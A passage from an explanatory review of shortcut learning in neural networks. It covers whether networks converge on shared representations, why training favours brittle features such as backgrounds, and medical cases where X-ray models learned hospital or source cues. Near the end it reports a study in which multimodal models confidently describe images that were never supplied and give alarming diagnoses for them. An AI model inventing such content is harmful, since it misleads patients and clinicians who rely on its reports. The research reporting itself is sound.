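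The most demanding assumption is that the two models agree exactly. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can come as close to agreeing as we like and still have representations that no linear transformation relates. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the differences between the models' log-probabilities, weighting each by the probability one of the models assigns. Suppose two models are both almost certain that a photograph shows a cat. One gives "dog" a probability of one in a million and "ship" one in a billion, and the other does the reverse. These differences add only about 0.000007 to the divergence, but the log-probabilities of "dog" and "ship" each differ by 6.9 between the models, and the equations above depend on the log-probabilities.

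In the proof, Nielsen and colleagues rearrange the clusters that a model assigns to different labels, then make both versions increasingly confident. In one numerical example, the divergence between the two versions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as confidence rose. A measure that equals 1 when a linear transformation relates the two representations never rose above 0.001.

That pair of models was built by hand, and the evidence from trained networks is weaker. Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and restricted each representation to two dimensions. In one network the trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another they lay between automobiles and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.18 and 1.19, but their outputs were far from identical, with a divergence of about 1.1. The experiment therefore shows that networks with equal scores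 can have different representations, but not that training produces such differences when the outputs are nearly identical. Fitting ten classes into a plane also leaves few places around each class for its neighbours. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

Two models could agree exactly without either having recovered the factors that produced the data. Other identifiability results, including many from nonlinear independent component analysis, add assumptions about those factors. If the assumptions hold, a model that fits the data perfectly must recover the factors up to a small set of transformations. Nielsen and colleagues warn that such results, including those of Reizinger and colleagues, may not be enough in practice, because training only approaches a perfect fit. They also cite Träuble and colleagues, who showed that methods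 that assume independent factors are not robust when the factors are correlated. Those methods would therefore be least dependable on data like Waterbirds, where a shortcut is available.

### Are large networks converging?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give the most optimistic answer in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave 1,024 pictures to the vision model and the pictures' captions to the language model, then found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model's representation. The score is the average share of neighbours the two models have in common. It would be 1 for identical representations and about 0.01 by chance.

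Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods matched those of vision models. They also compared 78 vision models and found that the representations of models that did well on a range of tasks were more similar to one another than those of models that did badly. Earlier researchers had found that they could often connect the first layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned transformation and still get good performance.

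Huh and colleagues offer three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to contain the best solution, and training favours simple solutions. The argument from many tasks is plausible for a general-purpose model, but it gives little reason to expect convergence in a classifier that only reads chest scans. Huh and colleagues concede that special-purpose systems may use shortcuts or representations "detached from reality". They also note that the agreement between vision and language reached only 0.16, and leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real difference.

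The evidence for convergence also depends on how one measures it. A popular alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that wide networks get higher CKA scores even when their representations are random and unrelated. Deep networks also have an advantage, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs.

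Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which picture went with which caption, recalculating the similarity, and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that as models become more capable, their representations become more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but not in the overall arrangement of inputs. They present this as a refinement of the hypothesis rather than a refutation.

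Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, cast doubt on the agreement about neighbours too. In a pool of 1,024 pictures, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it, because the pool contains nothing closer. In a pool of millions, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model might match its caption with one about the same model of car. When they enlarged the pool to 15 million, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between models of the same modality, such as two vision models, stayed stable as the pool grew.

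When they instead counted the nearest 1% of the pool as neighbours, the agreement between vision and language stayed roughly constant. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction may be agreement about broad categories. Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement rises with language ability but levels off for recent models. A score of 0.008 is still far above chance in such a large pool, but identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Vision and language models probably share broad categories, but the evidence that they share anything finer is now weak.

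Some of the remaining similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. It attributes much of the similarity to the models' common architecture, and finds that trained models are most similar in how they represent their inputs and much less similar in the later steps that lead to an answer. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), by contrast, calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what the representations are converging to.

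Complete convergence would not remove shortcuts either. Huh and colleagues give a mathematical account of where it might lead, for an idealised world in which pictures and captions each preserve all the information about an event. They consider a network trained to distinguish observations that occur together from observations that do not. With enough data, it learns a representation in which

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

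The quantity in brackets measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. It is the same for pictures and captions, so networks trained on either should learn the same pattern of similarities.

But gulls occur near water more often than chance would predict, so this ideal representation places gulls close to water. That describes the world accurately, but the same association misleads a bird classifier. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more faithfully rather than remove them. If many models did converge on one representation, they might also fail on the same cases. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical objection that, without a criterion for what a representation is about, a measured similarity may be a spurious correlation.

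### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A network can also be compared with a known account of how its data arose. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated many solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict the positions of the planets. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have needed few examples to do this well, but its predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that fitted those predictions, the result did not resemble Newton's law, and it changed with the portion of the data they used.

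This experiment is one case of a general test called an *inductive bias probe*. The researcher specifies the true state behind each input, such as the position of the pieces in the board game Othello, and creates many small datasets in which the answer depends only on that state. After being fine-tuned on each dataset, a model that has learned the state should give the same answer to inputs that share it, and should often give different answers to inputs that don't. The Othello models instead tended to group positions by their legal next moves. They had been trained to predict moves, and different positions can allow the same moves, so training did little to make them distinguish such positions.

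The orbit result is less surprising given that Kepler predicted the motions of the planets from geometrical regularities without knowing the law of gravity. A network trained only on positions can likewise do so without representing forces. The probe also measures how a model extrapolates after fine-tuning, so the activations might contain information about the true state that the model does not use. The result does not contradict Huh and colleagues, because two networks could group planetary orbits in the same way and both extrapolate by the wrong law. The probe has some practical value, because models that did better on it also did better when fine-tuned for new tasks that depended on the true state.

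*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Kumar and colleagues, suggests that even a network with the right outputs may be badly organised inside. It proposes that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations", in which information that belongs together is split into separate, redundant pieces (fracture) and functions that should be independent interfere with one another (entanglement). A bird classifier with a fractured representation might have one detector for bills against water and another for bills against trees. It could label every test image correctly, yet further training to improve one detector might leave the other unchanged.

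The hypothesis came from observations in neuroevolution (designing networks by simulated evolution) and artificial life, so it is uncertain how far it applies to large general-purpose models. The identifiability theorem does not exclude it, because networks with equivalent last layers can still differ in earlier ones. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) relates the idea to causation: two representations may be indistinguishable on observed data but disagree once someone intervenes to change one of the underlying factors.

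Anyone choosing between models with equal scores therefore needs another criterion. D'Amour and colleagues recommend adding requirements specific to the application, and expect that this need not reduce ordinary accuracy when the problem is underspecification. In a preliminary test, they trained the kidney model without the time of day, and it predicted just as well on ordinary test data. Other shortcuts do improve the score, and D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate model on such data would use them whatever its seed. Removing the marks would lower the classifier's test score, even if it made the classifier more useful to a doctor who had not yet examined the patient.

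## Why do networks rely on features that later fail?

Random seeds explain only a small part of the accuracy that networks lose when the data change. Most of the reliance on brittle features must therefore come from the data, the architecture and the training method, which stay the same across repeated training runs. A classifier with only two weights can show several of the causes.

### A classifier with two weights

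Suppose each photograph of a bird is represented by two numbers, and its label y is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The core feature, the bill, equals y for every bird. The shortcut, the background, is larger in magnitude and equals 5y for 90% of birds and −5y for the other 10%. Logistic regression multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and predicts "waterbird" if the total is positive. Its loss on one photograph is log(1 + e^(−y·total)).

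If both weights start at zero, one gradient step sets each weight to η/2 times the average of y times its input. That average is 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4 for the background and 1 for the bill, so the weights become 2η and 0.5η. Multiplied by the inputs, the background moves the total by 10η and the bill moves it by 0.5η. In general, after one step a feature contributes in proportion to

size² × (2p − 1)

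where p is how often the feature agrees with the label. This gives 20 for the background and 1 for the bill. Size enters twice because a larger input produces a larger gradient, and then also multiplies the weight that results. The classifier follows the background whenever the two features disagree, so it scores 90% on the training data. If someone reverses the link, so that the background misleads for 90% of birds, it scores 10%.

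### Why longer training may not help

More training steps can repair this classifier. The background's contribution soon reaches about 2.2, where the updates from the majority of birds, which it predicts correctly, cancel those from the rest. The bill's weight keeps growing because the bill predicts every label correctly. With a step size of 0.1, the bill overtakes the background after roughly 100 steps, and from then on the classifier labels every bird correctly. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a known result about logistic regression on classes that some set of weights separates perfectly. Gradient descent eventually points the weights in the direction of the separating weights with the smallest sum of squares, which in this example use only the bill.

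But someone who stopped after 50 steps would have a classifier that follows the background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021) call this a *statistical skew*, where training would eventually drop the shortcut, but only after a long time. They contrast it with a *geometric skew*, where the classifier that training converges to still uses the shortcut.

A small change to the example produces a geometric skew. Suppose there are 100 training photographs, and each also has a unique mark of size 10, such as an odd patch of pixels. In the separating weights with the smallest sum of squares, the background now contributes 0.56 and the bill 0.28. The marks supply the rest, which is 0.17 for an ordinary photograph and 1.28 for one with a misleading background. The classifier is right on every training photograph because it has memorised the exceptions. On a new photograph the marks are useless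 and the background counts twice as much as the bill, so accuracy is again 90%, or 10% with the link reversed. Further training cannot change this. Networks with millions of weights have many ways to memorise a few exceptions, so this may be common.

Training also fails to correct the classifier if the background matches the label for every training bird. Each step then changes the two weights in the same proportion, so the background contributes 25 times as much as the bill however long training lasts. When the two contributions total 4, the bill's is only 0.15. The gradient from each photograph is proportional to the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label, which by then has fallen from 50% to 1.8%. The background has therefore removed most of the error that would otherwise have increased the bill's weight. Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) named this effect *gradient starvation*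 and studied cases in which a network trained to minimise the usual classification loss learns some predictive features but not other relevant ones.

Sometimes the shortcut predicts the label better than the intended feature does in the training data. Suppose that mud or poor light makes the bill misleading in 15% of photographs, independently of the background. The best possible weights then give the background a contribution of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 and the bill log(0.85/0.15) = 1.7, so even an ideal statistician with only these data would follow the background when the two disagree.

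### Simple features first, or only

Networks also need more complicated rules to use some features than others. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's complexity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that makes the best use of it. For example, a simple rule based on colour can tell white swans from bears, except for polar bears, while a rule based on shape is more complicated but nearly always right.

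One experiment used artificial data with 50 coordinates, each of which predicted the label perfectly. In one coordinate, a single cut separated the two classes. In the other 49, the classes alternated across five bands. To test which coordinates a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a coordinate's values among the examples, which destroyed its link with the label. When they shuffled the simple coordinate, the network could no longer tell the classes apart. When they shuffled all 49 complex ones, neither its answers nor its confidence changed. When trained without the simple coordinate, the same networks learned the bands and reached 100% accuracy, so they had ignored the bands earlier despite being able to learn them.

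Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images with a handwritten zero or one above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

In another dataset the simple coordinate was right only 95% of the time, while each complex one was always right. The networks still relied on the simple coordinate alone, and scored about 95% on new data. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they had fitted many of the exceptions without learning the bands, much as the two-weight classifier used the private marks. Here simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple functions first or only those, made the networks do worse on new data of the same kind, although people often cite it to explain why networks do well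 on new data.

However, this evidence comes from unusual data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic datasets because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Researchers can easily count the bands in a coordinate they built, but nobody can count the straight pieces a network needs to recognise a bill. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings extend to natural data.

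### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that when two image features predicted the label equally well, networks favoured one of them, typically the one that a linear readout could recover better from the untrained network. In some cases, networks relied on a feature with a linear link to the label even though a feature with a nonlinear link was more reliable.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's *predictivity* from its *availability*. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is whatever makes a network more likely to use the feature than its predictivity would justify. They generated data from two hidden numbers, a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more reliable, and made the shortcut more available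 by scaling it up before mixing both into the input. Because the features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would have used the shortcut a little, so they measured how much more a network used it than the ideal classifier did.

When the shortcut was amplified enough, networks used it more than the more reliable core feature, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. In one setting the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the core feature. Linear networks showed little bias. A fully trained linear classifier can offset a large input with a small weight, whereas the linear classifier in the two-weight example favoured the larger feature by 20 to 1 after a single step.

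Hermann and colleagues also used the neural tangent kernel to study a very wide network with one hidden layer and the nonlinear function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. They proved that such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's availability and μ is the distance of each class's average from the midpoint, in standard deviations. More predictive features have a larger μ. A feature that predicts the class correctly 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that does so 85% of the time has μ = 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as available. The theorem establishes which feature the network is more sensitive to, but gives little information about the size of the difference, which first appears in the ninth derivative of their measure of sensitivity.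 The proof also uses several approximations, and a network in the kernel regime does not learn features.

Hermann and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 on the bird photographs, with the bird a 99% reliable guide to the label, and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more reliable, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than an ideal classifier's would have. They concluded that the background is more available than the bird. Availability is defined as whatever causes this excess reliance, so the conclusion doesn't explain the result on its own. But they also changed the images in ways they expected to make the background less available, by enlarging the bird, blanking out patches of the background or removing the background's colour. Accuracy rose each time, so the idea has some predictive value.

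### Features that a network represents but does not use

Vasudeva and colleagues used images with a digit above a vehicle, like those of Shah and colleagues, except that the digit agreed with the label in only 95% of training images. After ordinary training with SGD, worst-group accuracy was 0.8%. When they retrained only the network's last layer on data in which digit and vehicle were unrelated, worst-group accuracy rose to 71%. The representation already contained much of the information about vehicles, but the last layer had not been using it. Shah and colleagues' shuffling test could not have revealed this, because it measures only outputs.

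The reverse error is also possible, since a feature can dominate a network's representation without dominating its behaviour. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two properties of a list of 32 binary numbers: an easy one, the value of one number, and a hard one, whether the sum of four others was odd. The trained networks reported both perfectly on new lists, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer's activations. The easy property's share kept growing long after the networks had mastered that property, and grew fastest while they were learning the hard one.

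Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the many ways a network can compute a hard property. A network may encode intermediate steps more strongly than the result. The gap disappeared when they both trained the hard property first and counted every pattern of the four relevant numbers. So if a bird classifier's activations vary mostly with the background, this might only be because backgrounds are easy to compute.

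### The choice of optimiser

These results depend on the rule that updates the weights. Adam, the default choice for training language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. On the first step, every weight therefore moves by the same amount, so in the two-weight example the background would contribute five times as much as the bill instead of 20 times. Training can also end at different weights. For linear classifiers on separable data, Adam tends towards the separating solution whose largest weight is as small as possible, instead of the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the version with private marks, that solution gives the background no weight.

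Vasudeva and colleagues found a similar advantage in nonlinear networks. They put a red patch on handwritten zeros and a green patch on ones and twos, trained a small network to separate the two groups, and then tested it with the colours swapped. The network scored 66.6% after training with SGD and 86% after training with Adam. On the images of digits and vehicles, switching from SGD to Adam raised worst-group accuracy from 0.8% to 14%, and from 71% to 85% when they retrained the last layer. Adam also gave better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and three other standard datasets, one of celebrity faces and two of text. It weakened the bias but did not remove it, since 14% is still very poor.

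Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, goes further in the same direction. It splits each layer's update into patterns by singular value decomposition and gives them all equal strength. Ordinary gradient descent learns strong patterns before weak ones, as in deep linear networks, while Muon learns them together, which might protect against shortcuts. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) tested this on images of handwritten digits, adding to each image one bright pixel whose position also revealed the digit.

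The network trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for much longer. The one trained with Muon began using the pixel earlier and eventually relied on it more than on the shape. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon did better than SGD instead. They attribute this reversal to the relative strength of the two features. A faint pixel is a weaker feature than the digit's shape, so an optimiser that learns strong features first will learn the shape. A bright pixel is stronger than the shape, so learning both at once helps. Vasudeva and colleagues' results fit this explanation if the shortcuts in their datasets are the stronger features.

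The experiment is also evidence against measuring a feature's simplicity by the shape of the decision boundary it needs. Straight boundaries are enough to read the label from the pixel, so by Shah and colleagues' measure, SGD should favour the pixel at least as much as the digit at any brightness. Yet SGD favoured the digit when the pixel was faint. However, Dragutinović and colleagues compared networks by the highest accuracy each reached, at any point in training, on images without the pixel. A developer would need such images to know when to stop training, and would therefore already have to know about the shortcut.

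Learning everything at once also has a drawback. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. The network trained with SGD could then count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, while the one trained with Muon did badly. The Muon network had apparently learned each step size separately, without finding the rule they share. These networks are very small, and Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to train large models with SGD, because training becomes unstable.

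### A game between training examples

Batch size may matter too. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) treats each training example as a player in a game. A player can push the network towards the core feature or the shortcut, and its payoff is how much its own loss falls. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common, though players occasionally switch at random. The game can settle with all players on the core feature or all on the shortcut.

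If every update uses the whole dataset, each player's payoff depends on what the average player does. The shortcut has an early lead, so choosing it gives a higher payoff, and Li and colleagues prove that under their assumptions all players end up choosing it. If updates use small random batches, some batches contain mostly players that favour the core feature. These players get high payoffs together, and their strategy takes over.

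The proof assumes that the network already contains separate subnetworks for the two features, and that one of them already recognises the core feature. To support this, Li and colleagues retrained a network's last layer with a penalty that favours using few neurons, and found that three neurons were enough for the digit and a different one for the colour. But such a penalty would tend to select a few neurons in any network.

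In experiments with coloured handwritten digits, the network had to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the colour agreed with the label for 90% of images. Colour accounted for 25% of the variation in the pixels and digit group for 17%, and the network learned colour before the digit. Smaller batches reduced its reliance on colour, while random noise in the images increased it. In a separate comparison, the network scored 97.1% on new images after training on the full dataset at once and 98.1% after training with batches of 128. Colour was still 90% reliable in those images, so this comparison does not show how either network would do if the colours changed.

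The theorem also fits poorly with other results. If small batches reliably led to the core feature, SGD should not have produced a worst-group accuracy of 0.8% on digits and vehicles. Li and colleagues suggest that a network that has learned too much of the shortcut early on may be unable to reverse this. They also note that, as with the private marks, the loss can keep falling as the network fits noise, which removes the core feature's advantage.

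### Failures under small perturbations

A network can also fail when the setting stays the same. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input, often invisible to people, that makes a network give the wrong answer.

Shah and colleagues attribute some of this vulnerability to simplicity bias. Suppose that 50 features each lie one unit from the point where they would indicate the other class. An attacker needs a change of length √50, or about 7, to overturn a classifier that weighs them all equally, but only a change of length 1 if the classifier uses a single feature. For their images of digits and vehicles, Shah and colleagues computed a single perturbation that fooled a network on most images, and 99.3% of it fell on the digit. On the artificial data, networks with different architectures were vulnerable to nearly the same perturbation, as expected if they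 all relied on the same simple feature. Training on perturbed examples, the standard defence, made the networks somewhat more robust, but they still ignored the complex features.

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that natural images contain *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. On this view, a network that uses them has made no statistical mistake. To test this, they altered images slightly so that a network mistook them for another class, relabelled them as that class, and trained a new network on the result. Nearly every label in this training set looked wrong to a person, but the new network classified many ordinary images correctly. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the label in normal data.

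A rival explanation is that features fail because of how a network stores them. A layer with 100 activations has room for only 100 directions at right angles, but a network may need to represent thousands of features. It can fit them in by letting their directions overlap slightly, which works as long as few features are active at once. This is called *superposition*. Two random directions among 100 activations typically overlap by about 0.1. Suppose an attacker raises 100 unrelated features by 0.1 each, choosing ones whose overlap with "bill" is positive. The network's reading of "bill" then rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a real bill would add, although no single feature has changed much.

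If interference is the cause, giving a network more room to represent the same features should make it more robust, and the perturbation need not contain anything that predicts the label. If the cause is non-robust features, whereas extra room should make little difference, the remedy is to remove those patterns from the data or stop the network from using them. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment shows that some perturbations contain predictive patterns, but it does not rule out interference as another cause.

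### Which accounts give a forecast?

The formula for the two-weight classifier predicts how much it will rely on each feature after one step, because the size and reliability of both features are known. Some of the work above comes close to making such predictions for real images. Given labels for colour and digit, one can calculate how much of the pixel variation each explains, and in Li and colleagues' data this correctly predicted the order in which they were learned. Hermann and colleagues correctly predicted that shrinking the background would reduce reliance on it. Dragutinović and colleagues' theory predicts that the better optimiser changes as a shortcut gets stronger, but they had to train networks to find the strength at which it changes.

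The other accounts mostly explain failures after they happen. Predicting a geometric skew would require knowing how easily a network can memorise the exceptions in a dataset, and predicting interference would require knowing how the network will pack its features. Both are easier to examine after training. Simon and colleagues include "predictive tools for dataset design" among the goals of a future theory, and such tools would have to provide this information before training.

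Like tests for known shortcuts, these forecasts require someone to name a suspected feature first, and even then a measurement of its strength can mislead. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) estimates availability on Waterbirds from 500 training images. The estimate rises with a feature's correlation with the label, so it mixes availability and correlation, which Hermann and colleagues tried to separate. Waterbirds also turned out to contain an additional shortcut, formed by the majority of the landbirds. The measure cannot detect a shortcut that the network learns later than another, so it can miss one even in a dataset that researchers built to contain a known shortcut.

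## How have brittle features failed in medicine, robotics and language tasks?

Researchers put the misleading backgrounds into Waterbirds on purpose, but hospital archives, robot recordings and collections of text contain shortcuts that nobody planned. Some of these shortcuts have caused errors in networks intended for serious uses.

### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

The pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues described came from a simulated screening task, and no hospital used it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a standard image network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested it on new X-rays from both institutions and from a hospital network in Indiana.

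They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The model could use the hospital as a feature. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% in the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% in the NIH ones. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set therefore came from Mount Sinai, compared with only about 20% of the X-rays without pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the images, gives an AUC of about (1 + 0.92 − 0.20)/2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues reported 0.861.

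A second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from the two training hospitals. It used a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but did not need it. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanning or image compression could leave identifying traces across a whole image.

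Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia detector relied on which hospital an X-ray came from. They built training sets with the same overall pneumonia rate but varied the rates at the two hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH. When 5% of the X-rays from each hospital showed pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 X-rays from there showed pneumonia, but the rise at the training hospitals is clear.

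The network's original score of 0.931 on the combined test was inflated, because telling the two training hospitals apart raised it. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone, so it did no worse in Indiana, where it scored 0.815, than within either training hospital. Networks trained at only one of the hospitals did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained.

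Training and using a model at one hospital does not remove the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network identified which of the two each portable X-ray came from without error. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers noticed the differences between the images, including inverted colours, only when they looked through them by hand.

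### COVID-19 and the source of the image

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks to see what they had learned, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images came from a set of more than 112,000 NIH X-rays. So any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. As in the two-weight example, a shortcut that matches every label can leave little error from which to learn the core feature.

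When DeGrave and colleagues tested the networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Simpler networks did no better. The drop remained when the researchers counted an outside X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs don't fully explain it.

To find the features responsible, they made *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most influenced the network's answer. The maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also left–right markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. The researchers then edited images to check. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative one by about a million. In another negative X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended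 to appear in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. In each case, only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised the odds more. These results come from individual images, but they show that the network's answer could depend on details with no medical meaning.

Choosing the data more carefully did not solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Valencian X-rays, where positive and negative images came from the same region, but these networks did badly on the first dataset. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the positive and negative sets covered different periods.

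They also warned that testing on outside data can fail to reveal a shortcut. In both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both sites, a network could rely on it and still pass the outside test. Zech and colleagues gave a similar example involving collapsed lungs. Doctors treat these by inserting a chest tube, so a network might learn to detect the tube. It could then do well at every hospital on patients who had already been treated, but miss untreated patients who needed a tube.

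### Medical models since 2025

Newer medical networks still encode where an image came from. The 2026 review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes a test of 20 large pathology models on almost 100,000 image patches from 34 medical centres. Several grouped the patches more by centre than by biological type.

The review cautions that a network may encode information about the hospital without relying on it. It cites Zhang (2026), who removed most of the hospital information from one model's features. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The model's diagnoses evidently did not depend on most of the hospital information.

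Other networks do come to rely on such information. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (2026) studies scans that use light to produce sound in the body. A classifier trained on data in which the choice of scanner was correlated with disease performed much worse once that correlation changed, while the performance of a classifier trained without the correlation stayed stable.

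Recent medical systems also include general-purpose *multimodal models*, which accept both pictures and text. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that when one of these models separated normal from abnormal chest X-rays, one of the main concepts it used was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. These are often signs that a doctor already suspects illness, so they have the same drawback as chest tubes.

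*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six released models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on medical exam questions that came with images. GPT-5 correctly answered 80.9% of questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) with the images and 67.6% without them. On questions from another journal, *JAMA*, its accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.9% without the images.

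This does not necessarily indicate a shortcut, because many of the questions describe the patient. A cough and fever often accompany pneumonia, so a doctor would use them to diagnose it, and they would still be informative in a clinic. Gu and colleagues, however, call it shortcut learning if a model does the same.

In their next, more convincing test, the researchers selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right without it, when guessing would give 20%. Shuffling the answer options reduced this to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with options from unrelated questions, accuracy fell to exactly 20%. The model had apparently been using the set of options, either because it had seen the questions before or because wrong options written for a question give hints about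 the right one, and neither would help with a patient.

Gu and colleagues also replaced the images in 40 questions so that a different option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and the researchers concluded that it relied on learned pairings of images and answers. However, a model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers and scored below 20%, so GPT-5 must have changed many answers correctly. The researchers also acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret.

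*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when the researchers removed the images without telling the models. That figure is not adjusted for guessing. On a test with four options, a model that scores 80% with images would keep 31% of its accuracy by guessing alone.

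Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only model on the training questions of a large chest X-ray benchmark. Without access to any X-rays, it did better on new questions from the benchmark than all the leading multimodal models, and better than radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned regularities in how the questions were written.

So far, this is a failure of the tests more than of the models, since a model that can pass without the image may still use it when it is there. But Asadi and colleagues also found that when a question referred to a missing image, the models they tested confidently described its details more than 60% of the time on average. They asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from several kinds of missing image, 200 times for each kind, and it reported disease more often than normal results. Common answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack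 that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

### Robots that follow the camera

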